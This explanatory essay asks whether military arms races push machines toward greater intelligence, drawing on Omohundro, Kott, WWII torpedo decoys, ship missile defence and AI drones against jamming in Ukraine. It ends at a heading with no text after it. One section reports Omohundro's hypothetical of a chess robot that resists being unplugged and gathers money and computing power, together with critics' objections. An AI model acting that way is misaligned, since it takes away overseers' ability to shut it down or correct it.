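# Does military competition make machines more intelligent? Cyber arms races, adaptive defence and the prospects for arms control

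## What is the argument that military competition makes machines more intelligent?

Armed forces build weapons and software for use against opponents who will try to make them fail. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore predict that military competition will push armed forces to build more and more intelligence into their machines, from drones to the programs that attack and defend computer networks. Both this prediction and the prospects for arms control are disputed. If the prediction is right, it is unclear whether arms control could halt the process, and whether a treaty on software would allow verification, meaning that each party could check that the others were keeping it.

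An attack in 2025 near Borysivka, an occupied Ukrainian village on the Russian border, is a small example. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary attack drones. A new crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone that carries AI software, marked a building on the screen and let go of the controls. The Bumblebee lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

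Jamming drowns a radio or satellite-navigation signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. An ordinary attack drone depends on one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the camera picture, and it often crashes without them. The Bumblebee used onboard image recognition for terminal guidance, which means steering a weapon over the last stretch to its target. Jammers are a countermeasure, a device or tactic that defeats a particular weapon or defence, and the Bumblebee's software was a countermeasure against jammers.

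### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Opponents adapt. They study a weapon or a program and look for ways to make it fail.
2. An opponent who has learned a fixed behaviour can defeat it, because the machine will do the same thing next time.
3. Missions also grow harder. They call for reactions faster than a person's, for more machines than there are people to steer them, and for work where no radio link reaches.
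4. A machine that can perceive, predict, plan and learn wins back the effectiveness that resistance and harder missions took away.
5. Rivals respond in kind, with better machines of their own and with countermeasures against the new ones.
6. Therefore machine intelligence rises on both sides, and keeps rising while the rivalry lasts.

The argument involves two separate pressures. Adversarial resistance is everything an opponent does to make a system fail, such as jamming, deception, hiding, hacking and destruction. Mission demands are what a task requires apart from that resistance. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin, 2016) lists some of these demands among the military attractions of autonomous machines: one soldier can do the work of many, and operations can last longer and cover more ground. A drone that has to cross a mountain range beyond radio reach needs onboard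 navigation even if no one is shooting at it, and a mapping company would want the same capability. Only resistance produces the spiral in the argument, because opponents adapt after a machine succeeds, while terrain does not.

A similar sequence occurs in software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and a patch is the change that removes it. Malware is hostile software that someone plants on a computer to spy on it, damage it or take it over. Malware that relies on a single vulnerability to get in can no longer do so once defenders install the patch. Its makers can then look for another flaw by hand or have an AI agent search for another way in. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. The defenders' equivalent is adaptive defence, which changes its behaviour in response to attacks.

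Premise 5 is that these improvements amount to an arms race, a build-up in which each rival's effort is largely a response to the other's. There is some sign of this in Ukraine. The New York Times reported that Russian technicians took apart a damaged Bumblebee and forecast that its uses would expand, and that private investigators found AI components in downed Russian drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told the newspaper that such drones were at the centre of a new arms race. Fedorov was also arguing for buying more of them, but the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) also described the two countries as engaged in "an active technological race".

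The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt. Intelligence is only one way to make a machine effective again, and others may cost less. Some drone makers responded to jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which is unaffected by radio noise and requires no intelligence in the drone. How often intelligence works better than cables, armour or greater numbers depends on how measures and countermeasures follow one another in a given contest. *Secret Agent Man*, an essay on the defence and strategy website War on the Rocks, discusses nearly the same question for software, namely whether a program in a hostile and complicated setting must be "intelligent". It says the answer "is more complicated", since AI includes insect-like automata as well as high-level reasoners.

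### Intelligence, autonomy and speed

Much of the literature conflates machine intelligence, autonomy and speed, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Machine intelligence here means a system's ability to perceive, predict, plan and learn well enough to reach its goal in situations its designers did not specify. Autonomy is how much a system does without a human deciding or approving. Speed is how quickly it acts on what it senses.

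Arkin defined an autonomous system as a machine that, "once activated, performs some task or function on its own". A landmine meets this definition. It explodes without a human deciding when, perhaps years after a soldier laid it, and its only sensor is a pressure plate. A chess program, by contrast, plans better than any human player but does nothing until somebody asks for a move. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Computers were not very intelligent then, so the number of autonomous weapons is a poor measure of machine intelligence.

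Another article on War on the Rocks proposes replacing a single scale of autonomy with three independent dimensions: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine takes over. A weapon can change a lot on one dimension without changing on the others.

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage of these and similar drones found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas, so no operator could have steered or recalled the drones in flight. The experts say an operator sets a course for a place such as a petrol station, and on arrival the software picks the final target, such as propane tanks, which its makers trained it to recognise. These details come from Meduza's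 *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone…* (2026), which summarises the New York Times' investigation. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

That drone and the Bumblebee both used onboard software to recognise an object and steer into it. They differed in who picked the object, which is mostly a difference in autonomy rather than intelligence. An army can also want a drone that sees better without wanting it to choose its own targets. The Norwegian journalist Marius Valle (Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*) described jamming as forcing AI into Ukrainian drones while pilots still flew them by hand to the target area. He judged full autonomy possibly feasible but hardly desirable from a military point of view.

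### Omohundro's argument from rational design

Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher at Self-Aware Systems, made an early version of the argument in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), published in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. It soon became the journal's most downloaded paper, as Omohundro (2014) noted in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*. He claims that military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems, and that these systems will probably behave in harmful ways unless their designers take great care.

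The first claim rests on speed. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that most systems of the day needed a human for any novel action, which limited such actions to human speed. In computerised share trading, acting milliseconds sooner was already an advantage. Omohundro thought the pressure for autonomy was strongest in military conflict, where people die if a missile defence reacts too late, and saw the same pressure growing in cyber warfare. The ability to copy systems cheaply would add to this pressure, because a system that needs constant human attention is expensive to replicate.

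Speed by itself supports a prediction about autonomy, not intelligence, since a fast machine with a fixed rule would do until the opponent learned the rule. Omohundro got from autonomy to intelligence partly by definition. His slides for a talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2014), define autonomous systems as ones that pursue goals "in ways not pre-planned by their designers", which is close to what this debate means by machine intelligence. The slides also give a better reason to expect intelligence, listing what an arms race rewards as "Act faster", "Act smarter" and "Be confusing". Excerpts from the paper's preprint, which Omohundro (2013) posted with *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, explain the last item. In a conflict, each side would try to make the other spend its resources on sensing, storing and predicting its behaviour.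 Each side could then use unpredictability as a weapon, and the other would need to be good at prediction to defend against it.

For the second claim, Omohundro asks the reader to imagine designing the weapon control system of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars. This gap is an example of the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. The rocket may also be about to land in an empty field, so the controller has to weigh the expected harm against the expected cost of preventing it rather than try to stop every rocket. If interceptions succeed nine times in ten, the rate given in Omohundro's slides, firing is worthwhile only when 0.9 times the expected harm exceeds $100,000. The controller should therefore ignore any rocket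 whose expected harm is below about $111,000. When many rockets arrive together, it must also choose which to intercept.

Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes act inconsistently, and designers will want to avoid that when lives are at stake. They will therefore build machines that approximately maximise expected utility. An ideal machine would calculate the expected utility of each available action by multiplying the utility of every future that might follow by its probability and adding up the products. It would then choose the action with the highest total.

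No real machine can do this in full. With S possible sensor readings, A possible actions and N time steps, the calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computational steps. If each is ten, that is 10^21 steps. Designers must therefore approximate, and Omohundro argued that the best approximation changes as computing power grows. With little computing power, the best design is a fixed response to a stimulus. More power favours simple learning, then memory of particular events, then deliberation, then reasoning about one's own reasoning, and finally self-improvement. On this account, greater computing power makes more intelligent designs worthwhile, and competition gives people a reason to pay for it.

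Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expected trouble from the most advanced systems. His example is a robot whose utility function counts only games of chess won against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans that prevent unplugging score higher than plans that allow it. Plans that acquire money and computing power also score higher, because both help to win games. The robot therefore protects itself and acquires resources, although nobody programmed it to do either. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces this reasoning from a 2008 paper by Omohundro to its later restatement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would share the same few intermediate ones.

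Critics deny that the drives hold for every design. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists the objections that even a very capable agent need not know everything relevant to its own preservation, and that engineers could avoid autonomy and animal-like goals. Avoiding autonomy is harder for an army whose radios no longer work. The Iron Dome example also suggests a gap in the argument. A controller that ranks rockets by expected harm maximises a utility function, but resisting a technician is not among the actions it can take. The drives require a machine that represents its own shutdown as a possible future and has some means of preventing it. Omohundro granted that weaker systems might be unable to act on the drives, but he expected them to gather resources until they could, which assumes the tendency that critics dispute.

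Omohundro proposed that builders begin with limited systems, prove mathematically that these run only on specified hardware and shut down under specified conditions, and use them to help build more powerful ones. He also saw that such systems would be at a disadvantage against rivals, because constraints reduce efficiency and a safe system therefore needs more resources than a harmful one to match it.

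### Kott's argument from the enemy

In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Alexander Kott (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory described a future force of sensors, munitions, vehicles and robots, along with software that moves through the networks connecting them. Kott thought it not unreasonable to expect a million connected devices per square kilometre in a large city, many of which would belong to civilians or the enemy.

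The enemy sets this account apart from Omohundro's. Kott called the battlefield "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous". Unlike dust, which gets into every engine, an opponent looks for a particular machine's weak point. Kott expected the opponent to destroy machines with gunfire or directed energy, jam the links between them, feed them misleading information and, perhaps most dangerously, plant malware on them. Machines would therefore have to reason constantly about an intelligent adversary "that strategizes to deceive and defeat them".

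Kott derived from each kind of attack something the machine must be able to do. Jamming prevents a small device from passing hard computations to a distant data centre, so it must do them itself with a weak processor and little electric power, and cooperate with other machines over an intermittent connection. Deception spoils the data, and because both sides constantly change tactics, a machine sees only a few examples of anything new, mostly unlabelled and some possibly staged by the enemy. Human specialists would be too scarce to remove malware from every device, so Kott wanted a defensive software agent on board, a design he was helping to develop.

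Kott judged that operating intelligently under such conditions was "far beyond the current state of AI" in 2018, and that machine learning needed major advances before it would matter on a real battlefield. Question-answering programs worked well on encyclopedias but badly on fast-changing information that an enemy had distorted. Kott named the adversarial nature of the battlefield and its complexity as two drivers of the intelligence that battlefield machines would need. These correspond roughly to resistance and mission demands.

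In the paper, Kott assumed that combatants would comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and so wrote that munitions would not be autonomous and that humans would control them. No treaty contained such a ban in 2018, though diplomats were discussing one, and Kott conceded that nobody could predict what other countries would decide. If the investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia strike, it was the kind of use that Kott assumed would not happen. The case for more intelligent machines does not depend on the ban, however, because a sensor cut off by jamming needs to interpret what it detects even if it never fires at anyone.

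Kott offers a list of requirements, drawn up inside a laboratory that worked on meeting them. A requirement can go unmet for decades, or commanders can avoid it by changing the mission. Kott described the shortfall as it stood in 2018, but some of it remained at the front in late 2025, when Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that weapons with onboard AI broke down easily outside familiar conditions, could do only a few things and hit less accurately than a skilled pilot.

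### A weak version and a strong version

Omohundro and Kott can both be read as making either a modest claim or an ambitious one, and different evidence would count against each claim.

The weak version of the argument is that military competition produces more task-specific skill. Drones get better at recognising trucks, missiles at ignoring decoys, and intrusion software at finding vulnerabilities. For example, an analyst in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* said that the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle with no connection to its pilot. It would be evidence against the weak version if forces under heavy jamming tried such software and then gave it up for cables, shielding or larger numbers of simple drones. It would also be evidence against it if drones with the software hit no more often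 than drones without it under the same jamming, or if skill grew no faster where resistance was heavy than where it was light. Drones under full human control were still far more common in 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds, but this is weaker evidence because the weak version predicts only the direction of change, not when it will be complete.

The strong version holds that military competition pushes machines beyond particular skills to general intelligence, meaning competence across most kinds of task, and eventually beyond human ability. Omohundro's ladder suggests the same. Kott's requirements come close to it, since a machine that must cope with any trick an inventive enemy might devise needs broad abilities, but Kott made no claim about superhuman machines. Carl Shulman put the argument earlier and more starkly while at the Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned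 with the risks of advanced AI. Shulman (2011) thought developers could very probably avoid disaster with self-improving AI if they had plenty of time and made a careful central effort, but that an arms race "might not permit such caution".

Several findings would count against the strong version of the argument but not the weak one. Narrow skills might accumulate without combining, so that software good at spotting camouflaged tanks was no better at anything else. Commanders might prefer narrow systems because they can predict what those systems will do. General intelligence might also come from the civilian market, with armed forces buying it later, in which case military competition would not be the main cause. Omohundro's drives need separate evidence, because a very capable system that reliably accepts shutdown would count against them but not against the claim about rising intelligence.

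The strong version is also hard to refute unless it gives a date. Omohundro gave one in February 2013, when he expected "very powerful autonomous systems within the next decade or so". Drones that choose their own targets arrived a little later than that, but it is unclear whether he would have counted a few-hundred-dollar computer trained to recognise propane tanks as "very powerful".

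## Why would resistance and harder missions reward intelligence?

A countermeasure makes a weapon less effective, and a harder mission overstretches the people who operate it. According to premise 4, a more intelligent machine can make up for the loss. Whether armed forces will pay for such a machine depends on how large the loss is and what else could make up for it.

### What an adaptive weapon is worth

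In an invented example, an army sends 100 guided weapons, one per sortie, against enemy command posts. Each has a fixed seeker, a sensor that steers it towards the heat of the post's generator. The weapons hit 70% of the time for the first 20 sorties. The enemy then starts lighting stoves in nearby fields, and the hit rate falls to 15%. The army gets 14 hits from the first 20 sorties and 12 from the other 80, or 26 in all.

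An adaptive seeker learns to tell stoves from generators. It is a little less accurate than the fixed seeker against an unprepared enemy, but it keeps hitting 60% of the time, so 100 shots produce 60 hits, compared with 26 for the fixed seeker. It is therefore worth buying at up to about 2.3 times the fixed seeker's price.

That figure depends on how fast the enemy reacts. If the stoves appear after n sorties, the fixed seeker gets 0.7n + 0.15(100 − n) hits, which matches the adaptive seeker's 60 only when n is about 82. If the enemy took longer than that, the fixed seeker would get more hits and cost less. The enemy would also try to counter the adaptive seeker. If a new decoy cut its hit rate to 30% after 50 sorties, it would get 45 hits and be worth only 1.7 times the fixed seeker's price.

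Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, declined in Ukraine much as the fixed seeker did. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that it hit 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. Patt added that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The Japan Times (2024) also reported that the shells worked well at first. The Ukrainian assessments in the Sun Journal describe a slower decline, over months, to below 10%. Ukraine's army then stopped using the shells.

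A third weapon in the invented example has no seeker and flies to map coordinates using gyroscopes, so stoves have no effect on it. It hits only 50% of the time, but it is cheap.

| Weapon | Price | Hits in 100 sorties | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seeker | $10,000 | 26 | about $38,500 |
| Adaptive seeker | $20,000 | 60 | about $33,300 |
| No seeker | $8,000 | 50 | $16,000 |

The adaptive seeker costs less per hit than the fixed one, as the argument predicts, but the weapon without a seeker costs less than half as much per hit as either.

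The table leaves out the cost of getting a weapon to its target. If aircraft, fuel and expected losses add more than $52,000 to every sortie, the adaptive seeker becomes the cheapest of the three per hit, because a miss then wastes much more than the weapon. Intelligence should therefore become cost-effective soonest in weapons that are expensive or dangerous to deliver.

Larger numbers are another substitute for intelligence. Six fixed seekers that each hit 15% of the time have a 62% chance of scoring at least one hit, slightly better than a single adaptive seeker's. This assumes that their misses are independent, but one convincing stove might draw all six. Speed can also replace intelligence. An army that launched all 100 fixed seekers before the enemy reacted would get 70 hits, more than the adaptive seeker gets. If Patt is right about the two weeks, there is a good case for stockpiling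 a new weapon and using it all at once.

Hardening means making the existing design more difficult to disrupt. The JDAM, an American bomb that steers by satellite signals, has a simple fallback if it loses them, which is to estimate its position from its own motion. According to US Air Force figures in the Kyiv Post, half the bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with satellite signals and within 30 metres without them, provided the fall takes no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft supplies an accurate starting position. Under Russian jamming in 2023, bombs missed by anything from about 20 metres to about 1.2 kilometres. The fallback was evidently much less reliable in combat than specified, which leaves room for a more intelligent one.

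### Matching pennies

The adaptive seeker was valuable because the enemy kept using stoves. The game of matching pennies shows what happens when neither side has a habit to exploit. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then uncover the coins together. The matcher wins a penny if the coins match, and the evader wins a penny if they differ. A gunner who must guess whether a missile will come from the left or the right is in the matcher's position.

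Suppose the evader shows heads with probability p. A matcher who always shows heads wins p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, pennies per round on average, and one who always shows tails wins 1 − 2p. If p is 0.7, a matcher who has noticed the habit can win an average of 0.4 pennies per round. If p is 0.5, both averages are zero, and the matcher can't do better by thinking harder. The same reasoning applies to the matcher's choices, so two perfect players would both choose at random, and a tossed coin would do as well against either of them as the most intelligent machine.

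Intelligence helps in this game only while a player is predictable or still learning. After n rounds, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true one by about 0.5 divided by the square root of n. To be fairly confident that an opponent is not playing at random, the matcher needs about 25 rounds if the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, and about 400 if the figure is 55%. A machine that learns from fewer rounds has an advantage, but the evader can remove that advantage by using a random-number generator, which costs almost nothing. Omohundro expected unpredictable opponents to create a demand for better prediction, but in this game they do so only if they are still partly predictable.

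In real contests, one approach to a target is usually better than another, so the best random mixture uses it more often, and somebody has to calculate how much more. Staff can do this before the mission and load the answer into a simple machine. More importantly, opponents in war can invent new moves. The first enemy to light a stove added a new move that no mixture of the old ones could counter. Learning remains valuable as long as opponents keep inventing.

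*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) compares a clash between evenly matched AI systems to unarmed combat. Fighters first size each other up and try to mislead each other. Once they strike, they have to act by reflex, because stopping to think exposes them. On this account, much of the thinking happens before the fight, and the machine in the fight mainly needs to be fast.

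Learning also creates weaknesses. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that the more readily a system adapts, the more easily an opponent can train it to make mistakes. Few organisations can afford to build the largest models, so many weapons might share one, and an enemy with a copy could search it for inputs that make it fail. A thousand drones running the same learned model may be as predictable as a thousand running the same fixed rule. Feldman and colleagues recommended building several different models for each task and replacing them regularly, a defence that relies more on unpredictability than on greater intelligence.

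### When people cannot keep up

A mission can overwhelm its operators even if no opponent is trying to outwit them. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, argued that human defenders would not be able to protect a future army's networks because there would be too many devices, the battle would move too fast, links would be unreliable, and there would be too few soldiers, all busy with other work.

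Reaction time is the simplest of these limits. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers three kilometres in ten seconds. A crew that needs ten seconds to notice it, identify it and fire has to start when the missile is more than three kilometres away. A machine following a very simple rule can react sooner.

The number of machines one person can manage depends on how much attention each needs and how long it can run alone. Suppose a hypothetical ground vehicle needs 30 seconds of its operator's attention and then runs alone for four and a half minutes. One operator can look after ten vehicles, since ten half-minutes fill the five-minute cycle. If better software lets each vehicle run alone for 24 and a half minutes, the same operator can look after 50. If the enemy puts obstacles in the way and each vehicle needs help again after 30 seconds, the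 operator can manage only two. Resistance can therefore make a mission harder as well as make a weapon less accurate.

Security alerts work in a similar way, except that they arrive irregularly. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can handle at most 12 an hour. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time to finish an alert after it arrives is five minutes divided by the share of the analyst's time that is free. At six alerts an hour, half the analyst's time is free and the average is ten minutes. At 11 an hour, only a twelfth is free and the average is an hour, and an intruder may have finished by then. A network of 1,000 devices that each raise one alert a day produces about 42 alerts an hour, enough to keep three and a half analysts constantly busy. A network of 100,000 devices would need almost 350 analysts. Kott expected the number of connected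 devices in an army brigade to grow by several orders of magnitude.

Here too, some solutions need little intelligence. If half the alerts are duplicates, a rule that merges them halves the work. Armies have also dealt with the problem by delegating to people. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that squads, platoons and battalions exist mainly because of the limits of human cognition, since nobody could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. He thought a swarm of drones might coordinate without those layers, but expected that change to take several decades.

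A machine that loses communications must operate by itself at least until the link returns. A vehicle that can run alone for four and a half minutes is of little use where jamming cuts the link for 20 minutes. How much intelligence it needs depends on how much can happen during that time. An autopilot that holds a course may be enough on the open sea, but it will not be enough in a ruined city.

The shortage of experts is a better reason for intelligence, because it is a shortage of judgement. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, assumed that soldiers near an infected vehicle would have neither the skill nor the time to clean its computers. They thought human and machine attention might become a tighter constraint than radio capacity. A fixed script can delete malware that somebody has already identified, but unfamiliar malware requires a diagnosis.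 The defensive software might delete something the vehicle needs, but Kott and Stump accepted that risk where the alternative was death or destruction by the enemy.

### Homing torpedoes and towed noise-makers

The contest between acoustic torpedoes and noise-makers in the Second World War is a good historical test, because each side knew a fair amount about the other's equipment. German submarines had trouble hitting the warships that escorted Atlantic convoys, because these ships were small and manoeuvrable and often headed straight for the submarine, which made them a narrow target for a torpedo that ran in a straight line. In September 1943 the Germans introduced a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. When the underwater microphones in its nose picked up sufficiently louder sound on one side, the rudder swung hard over to that side. This was a small improvement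 in perception and involved no learning or planning.

In the acoustic torpedo's first large attack, on two convoys between 20 and 22 September, submarines sank three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged a fourth escort. Acoustic torpedoes hit at least three of the four escorts, according to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis from the end of the war.

The Allies countered the torpedo with a pair of metal bars that ships towed about 200 yards behind them. The water rushing between the bars knocked them together, which made more noise than the propellers and drew the torpedo away. The British and Americans adapted the idea from minesweeping equipment. They had learned of the torpedo by early 1943, and an American version of the device was in production by July. The Canadians started later but worked faster. Acoustics Today (2018) reports that three of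 them designed a noise-maker on the evening they heard about the torpedo. According to Legion Magazine, the first experiments took place on 21 September and the sea trials the next day, and 400 sets were being distributed within days.

People put a good deal of intelligence into using the bars, which needed none themselves. Analysts drew the torpedo's likely paths by hand, using templates for different speeds, turning circles and microphone sensitivities. They feared that the torpedo would pass over the noise-maker, stop detecting the sound behind it and carry on to the ship. The British therefore towed two noise-makers side by side, while the Americans judged one enough. In June 1944 the US Navy captured a submarine with two of the torpedoes aboard, and measurements showed that they were even less sensitive to sound from behind than the Americans had assumed. In October, engineers ran them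 against real noise-makers 20 times, and the modern type of noise-maker gave good protection. The reason emerged only after the war. The clatter was so loud that it drowned out the difference between left and right, and the torpedo swung too widely to close in.

An even simpler countermeasure was to change speed. The torpedo could detect a ship at 7 knots from only a fifth as far away as one at 15, because the slower ship was much quieter, though going slowly exposed it to ordinary torpedoes. A ship at 20 knots could usually outrun the torpedo, which travelled faster than that in a straight line but lost ground by weaving. The noise-makers had drawbacks too, because they interfered with the ship's own sonar, limited its speed and manoeuvres, and warned the submarine that the ship was coming.

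Nobody knows exactly how well the noise-makers worked. The American analysis counted 32 probable hits on anti-submarine ships. In seven of these the ship was towing a noise-maker, and in 22 it probably had no countermeasure in use. The difference suggests that noise-makers helped, but the count omits torpedoes that missed, and a success rate would also require knowing how many of the ships under attack were towing one. Gregory's *Under Water Warfare The Struggle Against the Submarine Menace 1939-1945* cites German records of 464 acoustic torpedoes fired for 77 hits, or about one in six. The American analysis found only 51 probable hits on ships of all kinds, so even the number of hits is uncertain.

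In the short run, then, something simpler won. The intelligence that mattered belonged to the analysts, interrogators and engineers who worked out how one fixed machine behaved and adjusted another in response. People can adapt equipment between batches as long as the enemy changes no faster than they can work.

The later history fits the argument better. The Germans developed a torpedo to overcome the noise-makers, but the war ended before it was ready. After the war, as torpedoes became more discriminating, the US Navy replaced clattering bars with an electric decoy, Fanfare, that imitated the sound of propellers. From 1987 an improved version of its successor, Nixie, could also counter torpedoes that sent out their own sonar pulses. These details come from *FXR to Nixie* (2019), a post on the hobbyist blog Influence of History, whose writer warns that secrecy has left large gaps in the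 record. Both sides' machines became more skilled over four decades, as the weak version of the argument predicts, although ships still relied on towing a decoy noisier than themselves.

### Automatic guns and anti-ship missiles

Ships had much less time to defend themselves. In 1967, the Israeli destroyer Eilat became the first ship attacked with anti-ship cruise missiles. Egyptian boats surprised its crew and fired four missiles, three of which hit.

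One American answer was Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun first installed on a warship in 1980. It searches for targets, identifies threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without human help, according to the US Navy's *MK 15*. In automatic mode, a version from 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the distance between those points in 18 seconds and would reach the ship 12 seconds later. At a supersonic 700 metres per second, the times are about eight seconds and five. The gun's maximum effective range is only about 1,500 metres, so the useful firing time is even shorter. A crew can switch on the automatic mode beforehand but can hardly decide separately about each missile.

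Phalanx is therefore fast and highly autonomous but not very intelligent. It picks out fast objects approaching the ship, much as the torpedo picked out noise. Later versions became somewhat more skilled, with better computing for manoeuvring targets and an infrared camera for small boats. Its makers also increased the rate of fire, made the gun turn faster and fitted heavier ammunition. NavWeaps notes that people increasingly consider the 20-millimetre gun too weak for modern missiles, a problem that better software would not fix.

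Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, compiled the known attacks from 1967 to 1992. Missiles hit 91% of the time against ships with no defences, such as oil tankers. Against warships that had defences but did not use them, because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment, they hit 68% of the time. Against warships that defended themselves they hit 26% of the time.

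Ships defended themselves mostly with cheap deception. They fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, or jammed the missile's radar, and many also manoeuvred. Schulte found that such measures defeated every salvo when an alert crew used them. Shooting missiles down was much less successful. The only confirmed case was in 1991, when the British destroyer Gloucester used a missile rather than a gun. Most of the guns in the record were aimed by hand, however, so it is weak evidence of how well Phalanx would have done.

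The 26% figure includes 47 Soviet-made Styx missiles that Egyptian and Syrian forces fired at Israeli vessels in 1973, none of which hit. Without them, the hit rate against defended ships was 43%. For attacks from 1982 onwards it was 45%, though that is based on only 20 missiles. Schulte thought the trend favoured the missile.

Deception could also send a missile towards another ship. In the Falklands War of 1982, the British frigate Ambuscade used chaff to divert two Exocet missiles. They flew through the cloud, locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a converted merchant ship, and killed 12 people. The chaff worked because the missiles could not distinguish metal strips from a frigate, so missile designers had a reason to build seekers that were better at telling them apart.

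Inattention was sometimes a bigger problem than a shortage of equipment. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate Stark for an Iranian warship and hit it with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had the means to engage the missiles, but the crew did not use it. A machine whose attention does not lapse would help in such a case without being intelligent, but only if the crew had switched it on. Commanders have reasons to hesitate before doing so. Scharre told Rodriguez that forces had seldom used air defences in automatic modes during conflicts, and recalled that the Patriot system had been involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

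Resistance did not quickly produce adequate defences for American ships. *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most still had only limited defences against cruise missiles 20 years after the first Phalanx. A 1998 navy assessment had found that only 12 amphibious ships had, or would get, systems that measurably improved their protection against near-term and mid-term threats.

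American and allied warships did better in the Red Sea between November 2023 and March 2024, when Houthi forces in Yemen attacked shipping. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American naval policy institute, updated Schulte's figures and found that no missile had hit a warship that defended itself. Wills credited improvements in defensive systems but considered the evidence too limited to be conclusive. Most of the missiles were old designs or home-built, and the Houthis had not fired salvos large enough to overwhelm a ship's defences.

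## What happened when jamming met drones in Ukraine?

Torpedoes and anti-ship missiles improved over decades, but in Ukraine drones and jammers have overtaken each other within months since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian investigators have also published much of what they found in Russian wreckage. Both facts make the war a better test of whether enemy resistance pushes armies towards more intelligent machines. When jamming stopped their older drones, both armies built more intelligent ones, but they also found ways around jamming that needed hardly any intelligence.

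### Radio control and the first jammers

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches through the drone's camera and steers it into the target by hand, over a radio link. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Russian units used portable jammers to protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones to disrupt radio much further away. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces.

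One early response to jamming was to improve drones' radios. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little jamming, so the drone transmitted on fixed frequencies. It did badly in Ukraine in 2022, and Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement. The German company Quantum Systems gave its Vector drone a radio that looks for another frequency when an enemy jams the one in use.

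Some Ukrainian drones have an even simpler answer to jamming, a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction when the link fails. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses a jammed area 500 metres wide in 25 seconds, after which the pilot can take over again. This fixed rule requires no perception, but it only helps a drone that is passing through. Portable jammers usually stand next to the equipment they protect, so the pilot loses control just when the drone needs the most precise steering.

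In the winter of 2024–25, jamming still often defeated drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, went home "a bit disillusioned" after six months with a Ukrainian FPV team. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeeded only 30 to 50% of the time.

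### How terminal guidance works

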